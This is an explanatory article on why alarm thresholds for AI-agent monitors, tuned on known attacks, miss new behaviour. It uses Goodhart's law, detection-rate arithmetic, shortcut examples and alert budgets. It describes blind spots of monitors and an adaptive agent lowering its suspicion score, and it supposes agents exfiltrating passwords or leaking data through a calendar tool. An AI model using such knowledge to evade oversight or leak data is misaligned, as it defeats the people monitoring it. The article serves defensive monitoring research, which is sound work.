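# Why alarm thresholds tuned on known attacks miss new behaviour by AI agents

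## What is an alarm threshold, and what does Goodhart's law say about it?

An alarm threshold is a fixed score at which a monitoring system raises an alarm instead of only recording activity. Smoke detectors, bank fraud filters and network intrusion detectors all use one. AI developers now use alarm thresholds to monitor AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act through tools such as a command line, a browser or a mail client. A second program, the monitor, reads a record of the agent's actions and gives it a suspicion score. If the score reaches the threshold, a person gets an alarm and looks at the session.

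The people who set an alarm threshold can test it only on attacks that someone has already seen or thought of. A threshold chosen this way can do very well in tests and still miss kinds of bad behaviour that nobody had collected. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked on a similar breakdown in monetary statistics in 1975, and people now refer to problems of this sort as "Goodhart's law".

### From a trace to an alarm

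In an invented example, a company asks an agent to free up disk space on a server. The agent lists the largest files, reads a configuration file, deletes some old logs, and copies a file of passwords to an address outside the company. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs in that session. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) write it as a list of pairs, (a₁, o₁) to (aₙ, oₙ), where each a is an action the agent took through a tool and each o is the tool's output.

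The monitor receives the user's task and some view of the trace. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), a monitor is a language model plus a written prompt. It sees the user's queries, the tool calls and the tool outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning. It writes out its own reasoning, then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10. If it gives no valid score, for instance because the model refused, the session gets a 5. The researchers chose a scale over a yes or no answer because the scale did significantly better when false alarms had to stay rare. Ben-Levi and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100. On both scales a higher score means more suspicion, but a score of 80 out of 100 does not mean an 80% chance of an attack.

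Suppose the disk-space session scores 83 and the threshold is 70. The system raises an alarm and sends the trace to a human reviewer, who may stop the agent and change the passwords, or decide that the copying was a legitimate backup and close the case.

OpenAI runs a monitor like this over its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the agents' tool use and reasoning, and finishes within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction. It assigns a category and a severity level and alerts the teams that investigate. According to a second news report, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the system reviewed tens of millions of traces over roughly five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers. Many of those came from red-teaming, in which staff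 produce bad behaviour on purpose to test a defence. No conversation reached the highest severity level, which could mean that the agents never did anything that serious or that the monitor scored such sessions too low.

The other common kind of alarm checks new activity for signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known attacks, such as a string, a command or a sequence of events. Ben-Levi and colleagues run YARA, a pattern-matching tool from conventional computer security, over every step of a trace together with the two steps before it. One of the sixteen rules they wrote covers the reverse shell, a connection that gives a remote party a command line on the machine. It fires when two or more of the networking and command-running elements typical of a reverse shell appear together. A companion tool, Gitleaks, searches for credentials such as API keys and private keys.

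In the disk-space session, Gitleaks should find a match if the copied file contains a private key in a standard format. If the file contains customer names instead, the list may have nothing to match, even though it is odd for a disk clean-up to end with a file leaving the company. The system of Ben-Levi and colleagues passes matches to the monitor as hints, whereas a simpler system would raise the alarm on the match itself. A signature list has no single threshold to adjust, though it contains small ones ("two or more"), and its coverage depends just as much on which attacks its writers knew.

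### The four outcomes

A session is either bad or harmless, and it either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. In the invented example below, testers set the threshold at 70 and run a monitor over 100 sessions that contain known attacks and 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
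| Harmless sessions | 50 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad sessions that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alarm, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 3,010 test cases for monitors, defines the miss rate as FN/(TP + FN) and the false-positive rate as FP/(TN + FP), where the abbreviations stand for the four outcomes in the table.

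Precision is the share of alarms that point to a bad session. In the first column of counts, it is 80 out of 130, or about 62%. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are bad, here 100 out of 1,100, or about 9%. The testers set the base rate by choosing how many attacks to include. Yang and colleagues paired every bad case with a harmless one, so their base rate is one half. Bad sessions are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, and precision drops as they get rarer, even if the detection rate and the false-positive rate stay the same. Reviewers can therefore learn very little from a test's precision about the alarms they will get in ordinary use.

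Nearly every paper on monitors also reports AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad session above a randomly chosen harmless one. With 100 bad and 1,000 harmless sessions there are 100,000 such pairs, and AUROC is the fraction the monitor puts in the right order, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it requires no choice of threshold, but it is less useful as a guide to alarms because it averages over every possible threshold, including those that would raise more alarms than reviewers could check. Two monitors with equal AUROC can have quite different detection rates at the threshold a team can use in practice, so Ben-Levi and colleagues report AUROC alongside the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate.

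### Choosing where the line goes

Raising the threshold in the example from 70 to 85 might reduce false alarms from 50 to 10 and detections from 80 to 55. A session like the disk-space one, which scored 83, would then pass unreviewed. Lowering the threshold to 50 instead might raise detections to 92 and false alarms to 200. No single monitor can avoid this trade-off by changing its threshold, because every session that scores above a higher threshold also scores above a lower one. Raising the threshold can therefore only remove alarms, both false and true.

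The trade-off between misses and false alarms is looser across different monitors. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors and found a correlation of −0.54 between miss rate and false-alarm rate, where −1 would mean that false alarms rose in strict proportion as misses fell. Many of the models had higher rates of both errors than some other model, so choosing a better monitor can reduce both. These monitors gave yes-or-no verdicts and had no numerical threshold to adjust, but changing the wording of the prompt had a similar effect. Requiring monitors to quote evidence for a verdict noticeably reduced misses of openly unsafe behaviour but sharply increased false alarms on the matching harmless cases.

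Teams usually set the threshold by first choosing a tolerable false-positive rate, because, as *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* notes, a high rate would overwhelm the human operators who have to check the results. Ben-Levi and colleagues call this rate α. The team runs the monitor over a set of harmless sessions and puts the threshold at the score that only a fraction α of them exceed. Then it runs the monitor over a set of known attacks and counts how many score above the threshold. The best monitor is the one with the highest count. Ben-Levi and colleagues fixed α at 5% on 620 harmless traces, so the threshold sits just below the 31 highest harmless scores. A much stricter rate would need a much larger set, because 0.1% of 620 traces is less than one trace.

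In this recipe, the harmless sessions alone set the alarm threshold. People use known attacks to judge whether the result is good enough and, more importantly, to adjust the monitor itself. Ben-Levi and colleagues rewrote their monitors' prompts repeatedly and kept a change only if it raised the detection rate at that same 5%, on 200 harmless and 200 attack traces reserved for development. They ran the final test on other traces, which is sound practice, but the attacks in it came from the same benchmark as the development attacks. A threshold "tuned on known attacks" generally refers to this whole procedure, not just to setting the threshold.

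### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's professional memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), describes how the law came about. He worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England from 1968. Research there around 1970 had found a fairly stable relation between how much money people in Britain held and the level of incomes and interest rates. It held for both narrow money and broad money, which adds interest-bearing deposits, and the Bank preferred broad money as its main gauge. The Bank used this stability as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone ought to keep money under control. The new policy began in 1971. Within a couple of years, broad money was growing far faster than the relation predicted, while the relation for narrow money still held. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the relation almost always broke down worst for the definition of money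 that the central bank had picked as its indicator.

In a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, was reprinted in a 1984 collection of his work. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia-style entry written in the first person, calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it.

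Other writers reworded Goodhart's law. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, put it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then wrote the version most readers know in a discussion of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Strathern, 1997).

For alarm thresholds, the measure is the detection rate on known attacks. It becomes a target when a team chooses its monitor, prompt, signatures and threshold to raise that rate. The team wants to know the detection rate on all bad behaviour, including kinds nobody has seen yet, but it can't compute that directly, so it uses the rate on known attacks instead.

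Goodhart's own wording fits this case better than Strathern's, since what collapses in it is a relation between two quantities. Call the detection rate on known kinds of attack D_known and the rate on new kinds D_new, and let w be the share of bad sessions in real use that belong to known kinds. If the known kinds turn up in use much as they did in the test, then

D_all = w × D_known + (1 − w) × D_new.

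If D_known is 80%, w is one half and D_new is 20%, the overall detection rate, D_all, is 50%. The test measures only D_known. A team can raise D_known to 95% and leave D_all almost unchanged, or even lower it, if the same changes reduce D_new.

None of this makes the 80% wrong. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities, not flukes, and that these depend heavily on the arrangements in force when the data were collected. Goodhart wrote that a regularity "will tend to" collapse, so the law neither guarantees a collapse nor predicts its size. People have to measure how far a particular threshold falls short on new behaviour. Later theorists have split the law into four variants, but for monitors a coarser division comes first.

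### New behaviour and adapting behaviour

The stand-in can fail because the behaviour is new, even if nobody is hiding anything. An agent given a new tool or kind of task might do harm in a way that resembles nothing in the test set. This is an example of what statisticians call distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was tuned on and the data it receives in use.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues isolates this case fairly well. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to recognise one known type of misbehaviour, insecure or rule-breaking code. Its miss rate on that type fell from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.03. By the usual test, this is an excellent monitor. But its miss rate rose to 0.86 on another type, coding answers that exploit a loophole in how the task is scored. The test cases were fixed and did not adapt to the monitor. The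 experiment is limited as evidence about agents: the model was small (though a version twice the size showed the same pattern), it gave yes-or-no verdicts, and training a monitor is a stronger intervention than moving its threshold. Still, it shows that gains on a known type can come with losses elsewhere.

The stand-in can also fail when there is an adaptive attacker, meaning one that changes its behaviour in response to the defence. The attacker may be a person who steers the agent from outside, or the agent itself. To adapt in this way, the agent must know something about how people monitor it. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal coding agents can in some cases inspect the documentation and code behind the company's safeguards.

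Both causes affected the British monetary data. In 1973 and 1974 there was an oil shock and a property bust, and *Goodhart's law* grants that these alone could be expected to weaken the old relations somewhat. But the rules had also changed, and the banks had responded by competing for deposits with higher interest rates. The measures that central banks had chosen broke down more than the ones they had left alone, which persuaded Goodhart that control itself mattered.

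A single missed session rarely shows whether the behaviour was merely new or somebody was adapting to the monitor. Either way, the table of outcomes records a bad session with no alarm. The cause does affect how well retuning works. If the behaviour was merely new, adding it to the test set and retuning the monitor should catch it the next time it appears. If somebody is adapting, they can adapt to the retuned monitor too, and the detection rate measured the day before may already be out of date.

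## In what ways can a well-tuned threshold stop measuring what matters?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides failures attributed to Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. In its model, a regulator wants some goal G but can only observe a proxy M, so the regulator picks a cutoff c and permits only states of the world where M is at least c. The paper defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal because of optimisation.

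For a monitoring team, a "state" can be one candidate monitor, including its prompt, signatures and alarm threshold. M is its detection rate on known attacks, and G is its detection rate on all the bad behaviour it will meet in use. The cutoff c is the test result the team requires before it accepts a monitor, whereas the alarm threshold applies to the suspicion score of a single session.

### Regressional Goodhart: the best score is partly luck

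Every imperfect measure contains some error, so anyone who selects for a high measurement also selects for error that inflates it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and model it as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the goal. They consider it the most fundamental of the four variants of Goodhart's law because it affects every inexact measure.

Suppose a team writes twenty detection rules and tries each on the same 50 known attacks. Every rule has a true detection rate of 70%, and the rules are independent, meaning that whether one rule catches an attack has no bearing on whether another does. On average a rule catches 35 of the 50, but luck spreads the measured rates around 70% with a standard deviation of

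√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best rule will therefore appear to catch about

70% + 1.87 × 6.5% ≈ 82%.

Suppose a team tests twenty rules on 50 known attacks, and each rule has a 70% chance of catching any given attack, independently of the other rules and attacks. The chance that at least one rule catches 40 or more attacks, and so appears to reach 80%, is about four in five. If the team then tries the best-scoring rule on 50 new attacks of the same kinds, it should expect the rule to catch 70% of them.

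The inflation is smaller when the team tests on more attacks or when the rules tend to miss the same ones. With 500 attacks instead of 50, the best rule would appear to catch about 74%. Real rules are rarely independent, since twenty wordings of one prompt will tend to miss the same attacks. If the scores of any two rules have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls from 12 points to about 6.

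Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, ran into the same effect on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models in which users vote between two anonymous answers. They submitted two identical copies of one model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models landed between them on the leaderboard. The error ranges overlapped, as they should for identical models, but a developer who could withdraw the lower score would have gained 17 points for nothing. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. (Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

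Picking the top scorer is usually still the right decision, but its score should not be taken as its true rate. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, explains that the winner's score is an overestimate, though the winner remains a better bet than the options below it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat ("just use Bayes!"), which here means pulling each measured rate back towards the average. Suppose the true rates of the team's rules vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and luck adds variation with the standard deviation of 6.5 points worked out above. Real quality then accounts for 5² / (5² + 6.5²), or about 0.37, of the measured differences. A rule that measured 85% therefore has an expected true rate of about 76%.

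The advice to keep picking the top scorer depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, M = G + noise, and finds only a weak form of the law when the noise is normal. But if the noise has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are common enough that, among the top values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G. Chance in a 50-attack test can't produce errors like that, but a rule that matches only those 50 attacks could, because it would score 100% and catch almost nothing else.

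The standard remedy is to test the threshold on a second set of attacks that weren't used to choose it. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 73% of them at least partly let test data, or other information unavailable in practice, influence the system's design. They also warn against calibrating thresholds on the test data, and say that strictly separating the data is enough to fix this. But separation only corrects for a threshold that happens to suit the particular attacks used to choose it. If the new attacks come from the same collection as the old ones, as in the test by Ben-Levi and colleagues, a monitor can pass the second test with no test data leaked and still fail on behaviour that neither set contains.

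### Extremal Goodhart: the relation fails outside the range where anyone checked it

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a measure leads into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The relation people learned may have been a simplification that works well enough only within the observed range. Or the relation may actually change outside that range, as when wind speed stops depending on height in the usual way above a certain layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

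A monitoring team extrapolates when it assumes that a threshold which catches known attacks will catch new behaviour at a similar rate. A simple model shows how wrong this assumption can be. Suppose the suspicion scores of harmless sessions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Known attacks have the same spread but a mean of 4, because the team has spent months training the monitor to detect them. A new kind of bad behaviour also has the same spread but a mean of only 1.5, so the monitor typically scores it as only a little more suspicious than a harmless session.

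The team wants a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it sets the threshold at 3.09, which a standard normal score exceeds with a probability of 0.001. Known attacks have a mean score of 4, which puts the threshold 0.91 standard deviations below their mean, and about 82% of them exceed it. The new behaviour has a mean score of 1.5, which puts the threshold 1.59 standard deviations above its mean, and only 5.6% of cases exceed it. The table gives the results for this threshold and three lower ones.

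| Threshold | False alarms per 10,000 harmless sessions | Known attacks caught | New behaviour caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 668 | 99.4% | 50.0% |
| 2.00 | 228 | 97.7% | 30.9% |
| 2.50 | 62 | 93.3% | 15.9% |
| 3.09 | 10 | 81.9% | 5.6% |

To catch half of the new behaviour, the team would have to lower the threshold to 1.5 and accept about 67 times as many false alarms. The middle rows are perhaps more worrying. Almost any team would raise the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5, because doing so removes nine in ten false alarms and lowers detection of known attacks by only 6 points. But it also cuts detection of the new behaviour from 50% to 16%, and the team would not see that drop in its test results.

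AUROC also gives little warning of this failure. In this model, it is 0.998 for known attacks and 0.86 for the new behaviour. At the threshold in use, the monitor misses more than nine in ten sessions of the new behaviour, but a reader who saw only the 0.86 might well think it still worked.

The means in this model are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If the new behaviour had a mean of 3, the strict threshold would catch 46% of it. If it looked just like harmless work, with a mean of 0, the threshold would catch 0.1%. Real suspicion scores on a scale of 1 to 10 are also not normally distributed. The model still shows that a threshold can perform well on known attacks and terribly on something new even when the test is done correctly, because the team cannot learn the mean of a population it has never sampled.

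### The error rate that a team can see

False positives are also easier to measure than false negatives once the monitor is running. Reviewers look at the alarms, so each day the team can count the false ones and divide by the number of sessions. Because nearly all sessions are harmless, the result is a good estimate of the false-positive rate.

Misses leave no such record. Someone has to read sessions that raised no alarm to find them. If one in 10,000 of those sessions is bad, a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognise it as bad. Arp and colleagues describe the same difficulty in older areas of security, where reliable labels for network attacks and malware are usually missing. Researchers need labelled attacks to build the detector that would help them find attacks to label.

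The false-positive rate from a test can be wrong too. Arp and colleagues point out that a team may choose an intrusion detector's threshold from test data and then struggle to get the same performance on real traffic, which is more varied. But a team that gets 60 false alarms a day instead of the expected 10 will notice within the week and raise the threshold. If the detector misses 94% of some new behaviour instead of the expected 50%, the team may not notice until there is an incident, and might not notice even then.

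Day-to-day tuning therefore favours the quantity that people can see. Each false alarm wastes a reviewer's time and gives them a small reason to want a higher threshold, while reasons to lower it don't come up as regularly. In the model above, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 3.09 lowers detection of known attacks by 17 percentage points, which the team can measure, and detection of new behaviour by 44 points, which it can't. If half of all bad sessions were of the new kind, overall detection would fall from about 75% to 44%, while the detection rate in tests on known attacks would still be 82%.

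### Causal Goodhart and shortcuts

Causal Goodhart, in the strict sense, requires somebody to intervene. A proxy and the thing it stands for can move together because one indirectly causes the other, or because they share a cause. Acting on the proxy, or on a step along the causal route, may break that link. Suppose a company uses its weekly number of alarms to gauge how often its agents leak data. Most alarms come from one upload command, so the company disables the command and the alarms stop. Leaks may have stopped too, or agents may be sending the same files by email, but the company can no longer tell which from the alarm count.

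People also use the term "causal Goodhart" for a problem more common in monitoring, in which a detector learns a cue that happened to accompany the known attacks but was not part of the harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it this way for reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, the reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify a cue that was only learned as regressional or extremal Goodhart, since nobody has intervened on anything. The mechanism matters more than the classification, and security researchers have studied it for years as spurious correlations, or shortcuts.

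An agent monitor might learn a shortcut if a red team produced all of the password thefts in the test set and, for convenience, always sent the stolen file to the same made-up domain. The monitor would learn to raise its score when that domain appeared. It would catch nearly every theft in the test, including those in a held-out portion, but give a much lower score to the first real theft, which would send the file somewhere else. A shortcut like this could easily produce the gap between a mean of 4 and a mean of 1.5.

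Arp and colleagues give a similar example from network security. If most attacks in a dataset come from one region of the network, a detector may learn a range of addresses instead of what attacks look like. They then looked for shortcuts in real systems, starting with detectors of malicious Android apps. Researchers often collect apps from a large archive that covers both Google's official store and several Chinese app markets. About 80% of the apps in the archive come from Google's store, but among apps that at least ten virus scanners flag, about 70% come from the Chinese markets. A researcher who samples without correcting for this ends up with harmless apps mostly from Google's store and malicious apps mostly from the Chinese markets.

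To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store. They added 1,000 malicious apps to each, from Chinese markets in one and from Google's store in the other. They then trained classifiers on each dataset using the features of two well-known detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS. With DREBIN's features, the classifier detected 96.4% of the malware from the Chinese markets and 84.6% of the malware from Google's store. With OPSEQS's features, the rates were 88.3% and 73.4%. The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless, so some of the apparent success at detecting malware was due to identifying the store an app came from. Accuracy, the share of all apps classified correctly, barely changed (from 99.4% to 98.0% for DREBIN) because most of the apps were harmless.

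Their second case is VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. In its dataset, certain buffer sizes (the amounts of memory a program sets aside) appeared almost only in safe code. A size of 32 occurred 116 times, 115 of them in snippets without a flaw. Arp and colleagues compared the network with a much simpler model that saw only short runs of neighbouring symbols and ignored the wider order of the code. At the same false-positive rate of 2.9%, the simple model caught 96.3% of the flaws and VulDeePecker caught 81.8%, although their AUROC values were nearly identical at 0.986 and 0.984. A model that can't follow a program's logic shouldn't find flaws that well unless the dataset contains giveaways. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) later reported that word counts alone can earn a high score on this kind of task.

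A third case suggests that some shortcuts are fixable. Systems that identify programmers from their code performed well on entries to a programming competition, where contestants often paste in a personal template they never use. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The code had always contained real traces of personal style, but the templates were easier for the systems to learn.

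Detectors for attacks on language models have the same problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined a classifier of malicious prompts built on the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers held out whole datasets in turn and checked which features remained useful. Of the 50 features with the most weight, 14 were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. Six of the 14 separated malicious from harmless prompts well in the full data, so checking whether they activated more often on attacks would not have exposed them. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes cues that training data for agent defences tends to contain: trigger words such as "ignore instructions", the position of the attack within the agent's input, and security-related subject matter. These cues cause false alarms as well as misses, since a harmless request to check a user's permissions can use the same words as an attack.

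Holding out whole datasets is a better check than holding out random sessions, because the detector can't benefit from cues that sessions in the same dataset share. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) mentions an evaluation that fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate and tests whether it carries over to a dataset the detector has never seen. Arp and colleagues also recommend simple baselines and tools that reveal which features drove a decision. They add that a cue may be spurious for one purpose and valid for another. For example, an unfamiliar domain is a fair reason to look at a session more closely, but the particular domain a red team always used is not evidence of theft in general.

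### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, a second party pursuing its own goals acts in ways that make the proxy a poor measure of the original goal. The regulator can create the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A company would run a similar risk if it trained an agent with a penalty for every alarm. Training would favour whatever lowers the suspicion score, so the alarm count would fall whether the agent became less harmful or switched to harmful behaviour that the monitor scores lower.

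An adversary can also exploit the other three variants, for instance by moving into a region where a threshold was already weak, so an untested gap is more dangerous when somebody has a reason to look for it. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls adversarial Goodhart the primary mechanism behind the original law. That fits the behaviour of the banks, which changed how they competed for deposits after 1971.

### Is plain distribution shift Goodhart's law?

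Suppose a company gives its agent a calendar tool, and the agent starts putting confidential notes into invitations to outsiders. The monitor misses the leak because no known attack involved a calendar. Nobody intended the leak, and the agent knew nothing about the monitor. Whether this is an example of Goodhart's law depends on the definition, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that wider use has stretched the term "perhaps to the point where it is ambiguous what the term means".

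There is a good case that Goodhart's law does not apply here, because it describes a regularity that collapses "once pressure is placed upon it", and there was no pressure on the agent to do anything. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) uses this narrow meaning in a formal model. A statistician fits a prediction rule to clean data, and people who know the rule then alter their own data, at some cost, to get a better prediction. The process that generates the true data never changes. In one version of the model, the resulting "Goodhart bias" equals t/c, where t is a limit on how heavily the rule may weight its inputs and c measures how costly manipulation is. The bias shrinks to zero as manipulation becomes prohibitively expensive, so there is no Goodhart bias when nobody games the rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) likewise treats a difference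 between training and test data as a related but separate concept.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart either. If tall people are on average better at basketball, choosing players by height gives imperfect results, but it doesn't make height a worse guide to ability than it was before. The post acknowledges that the gap between the measure and the goal may be larger at the extremes than people expect.

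Goodhart's law arguably applies to the calendar case even without an opponent, because pressure on a measure from the people who use it is enough. The defender's team tuned its monitor on known attacks and chose a threshold because the results looked good. Manheim and Garrabrant say that a form of extremal Goodhart occurs in statistics as "out of sample prediction", which nearly describes the calendar case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* goes further and counts overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to work on new data, as an instance of the law.

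Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, optimisation must *cause* the collapse, and a team can test for this in individual cases. It can run the tuned monitor and an earlier, untuned version on the same new behaviour, at the same false-positive rate. If both miss the calendar leak equally often, tuning did no damage, and "distribution shift" is the more accurate name. The team then needs examples of calendar leaks, or a monitor that depends less on examples. If the tuned version misses the leak more often, tuning caused part of the failure, and the team may do better to undo some of the tuning. The small model that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code is an example of the second case, because the training made it miss more of the scoring loopholes.

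## How many false alarms can a monitor afford?

Raising the alarm threshold lowers a monitor's detection rate, most of all on new behaviour. Teams raise it anyway because people have to read the alarms. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than anyone can read.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a monitor reads N sessions in a day. Let p be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. There are pN bad sessions, and D × pN of them raise an alarm. There are (1 − p)N harmless sessions, and F × (1 − p)N of them raise one too. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels:

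precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alarm given a bad session into the chance of a bad session given an alarm. The hypothetical monitor in the first section had a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Its precision was 62% because the testers had made one session in eleven bad. If one session in 1,000 were bad, its precision would be 1.6%.

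Dividing true alarms by false ones shows what a team can do about this:

true alarms / false alarms = p / (1 − p) × D / F.

The team controls only D / F, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. If a monitor already detects 80% of bad sessions, better detection can raise this ratio by at most a quarter, since D can't exceed 1. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it tenfold.

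Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring p. In his medical example, if a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

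Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs did) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so p is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, and his formula gives these results:

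| False-positive rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision at 100% detection | Precision at 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

In the top row, losing 30% of detections lowers precision by 9 points, while a tenfold rise in the false-positive rate lowers it by 50 points. This is why Axelsson called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

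Axelsson's weakest assumption is about how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. In a longer version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he set the limit at half of all alarms, but acknowledged that nobody had tested this in intrusion detection. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people would have lost faith in the device by that point. He also compared published test results with the false-alarm rate he required. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best ones came close to meeting the requirement, but he suspected that the main evaluation overstated their performance because its harmless traffic resembled the training data.

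A low base rate also makes the absence of an alarm look more reassuring than it is. When bad events are this rare, nearly every event without an alarm is harmless, whether or not the monitor works. If one session in 10,000 were bad, a monitor could never raise an alarm and 99.99% of the sessions it passed would still be harmless.

### An alert budget for agents

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and 10 of them are bad. Its monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would look good in most papers. Each day it raises 8 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so precision is 0.8%.

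The company's reviewers can properly examine 100 alarms a day, which is their alert budget. If the monitor still raised 8 true alarms, there would be room for 92 false ones, so the false-positive rate would have to fall to 92 / 99,990, or about 0.09%. This limit is roughly the alert budget divided by the number of sessions, so the base rate hardly affects it. With only one bad session a day, the limit would be about 0.1%. With a million sessions and the same reviewers, it would be about 0.01%.

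If the company gets there by raising the threshold, it will lose some of its 8 true alarms. How many depends on how the scores are distributed. The previous section's model of normally distributed scores reproduces the 80% detection rate at 1% false positives if known kinds of bad session have a mean of 3.17 instead of 4. The new behaviour keeps its mean of 1.5. The table assumes that all ten bad sessions are of known kinds, and its last column gives the share of new behaviour that the same threshold would catch.

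| Threshold | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision | New behaviour caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 3.11 | 95 | 5.2 | 5% | 5% |
| 4.15 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 50% | 0.4% |

If the company meets the budget, it loses about three of its eight daily detections and three quarters of any detections of the new behaviour. If it also met Axelsson's 50% standard, it would make fewer than two detections a day. The real losses could be larger or smaller, because these estimates depend on the extreme tail of the harmless scores.

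A false-positive rate this low is also hard to verify. If a monitor raises no alarms on n harmless sessions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.09%, the company would therefore need about 3,300 harmless sessions without a false alarm, and those sessions would have to resemble its real work.

### What false alarms do to the people who read them

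Most of the evidence comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems and investigate alarms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. The "99%" in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms at one centre that were false.

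Not all practitioners share these opinions. In an earlier interview study, SOC staff did not regard false positives as a significant problem, and Alahmadi and colleagues set out partly to explain why. Their explanation is that people use "false positive" for two different things. Sometimes the tool is wrong and no security event took place. More often, according to the analysts, the tool has correctly matched its rule, but the activity has a legitimate business reason. One interviewee called this a "benign trigger".

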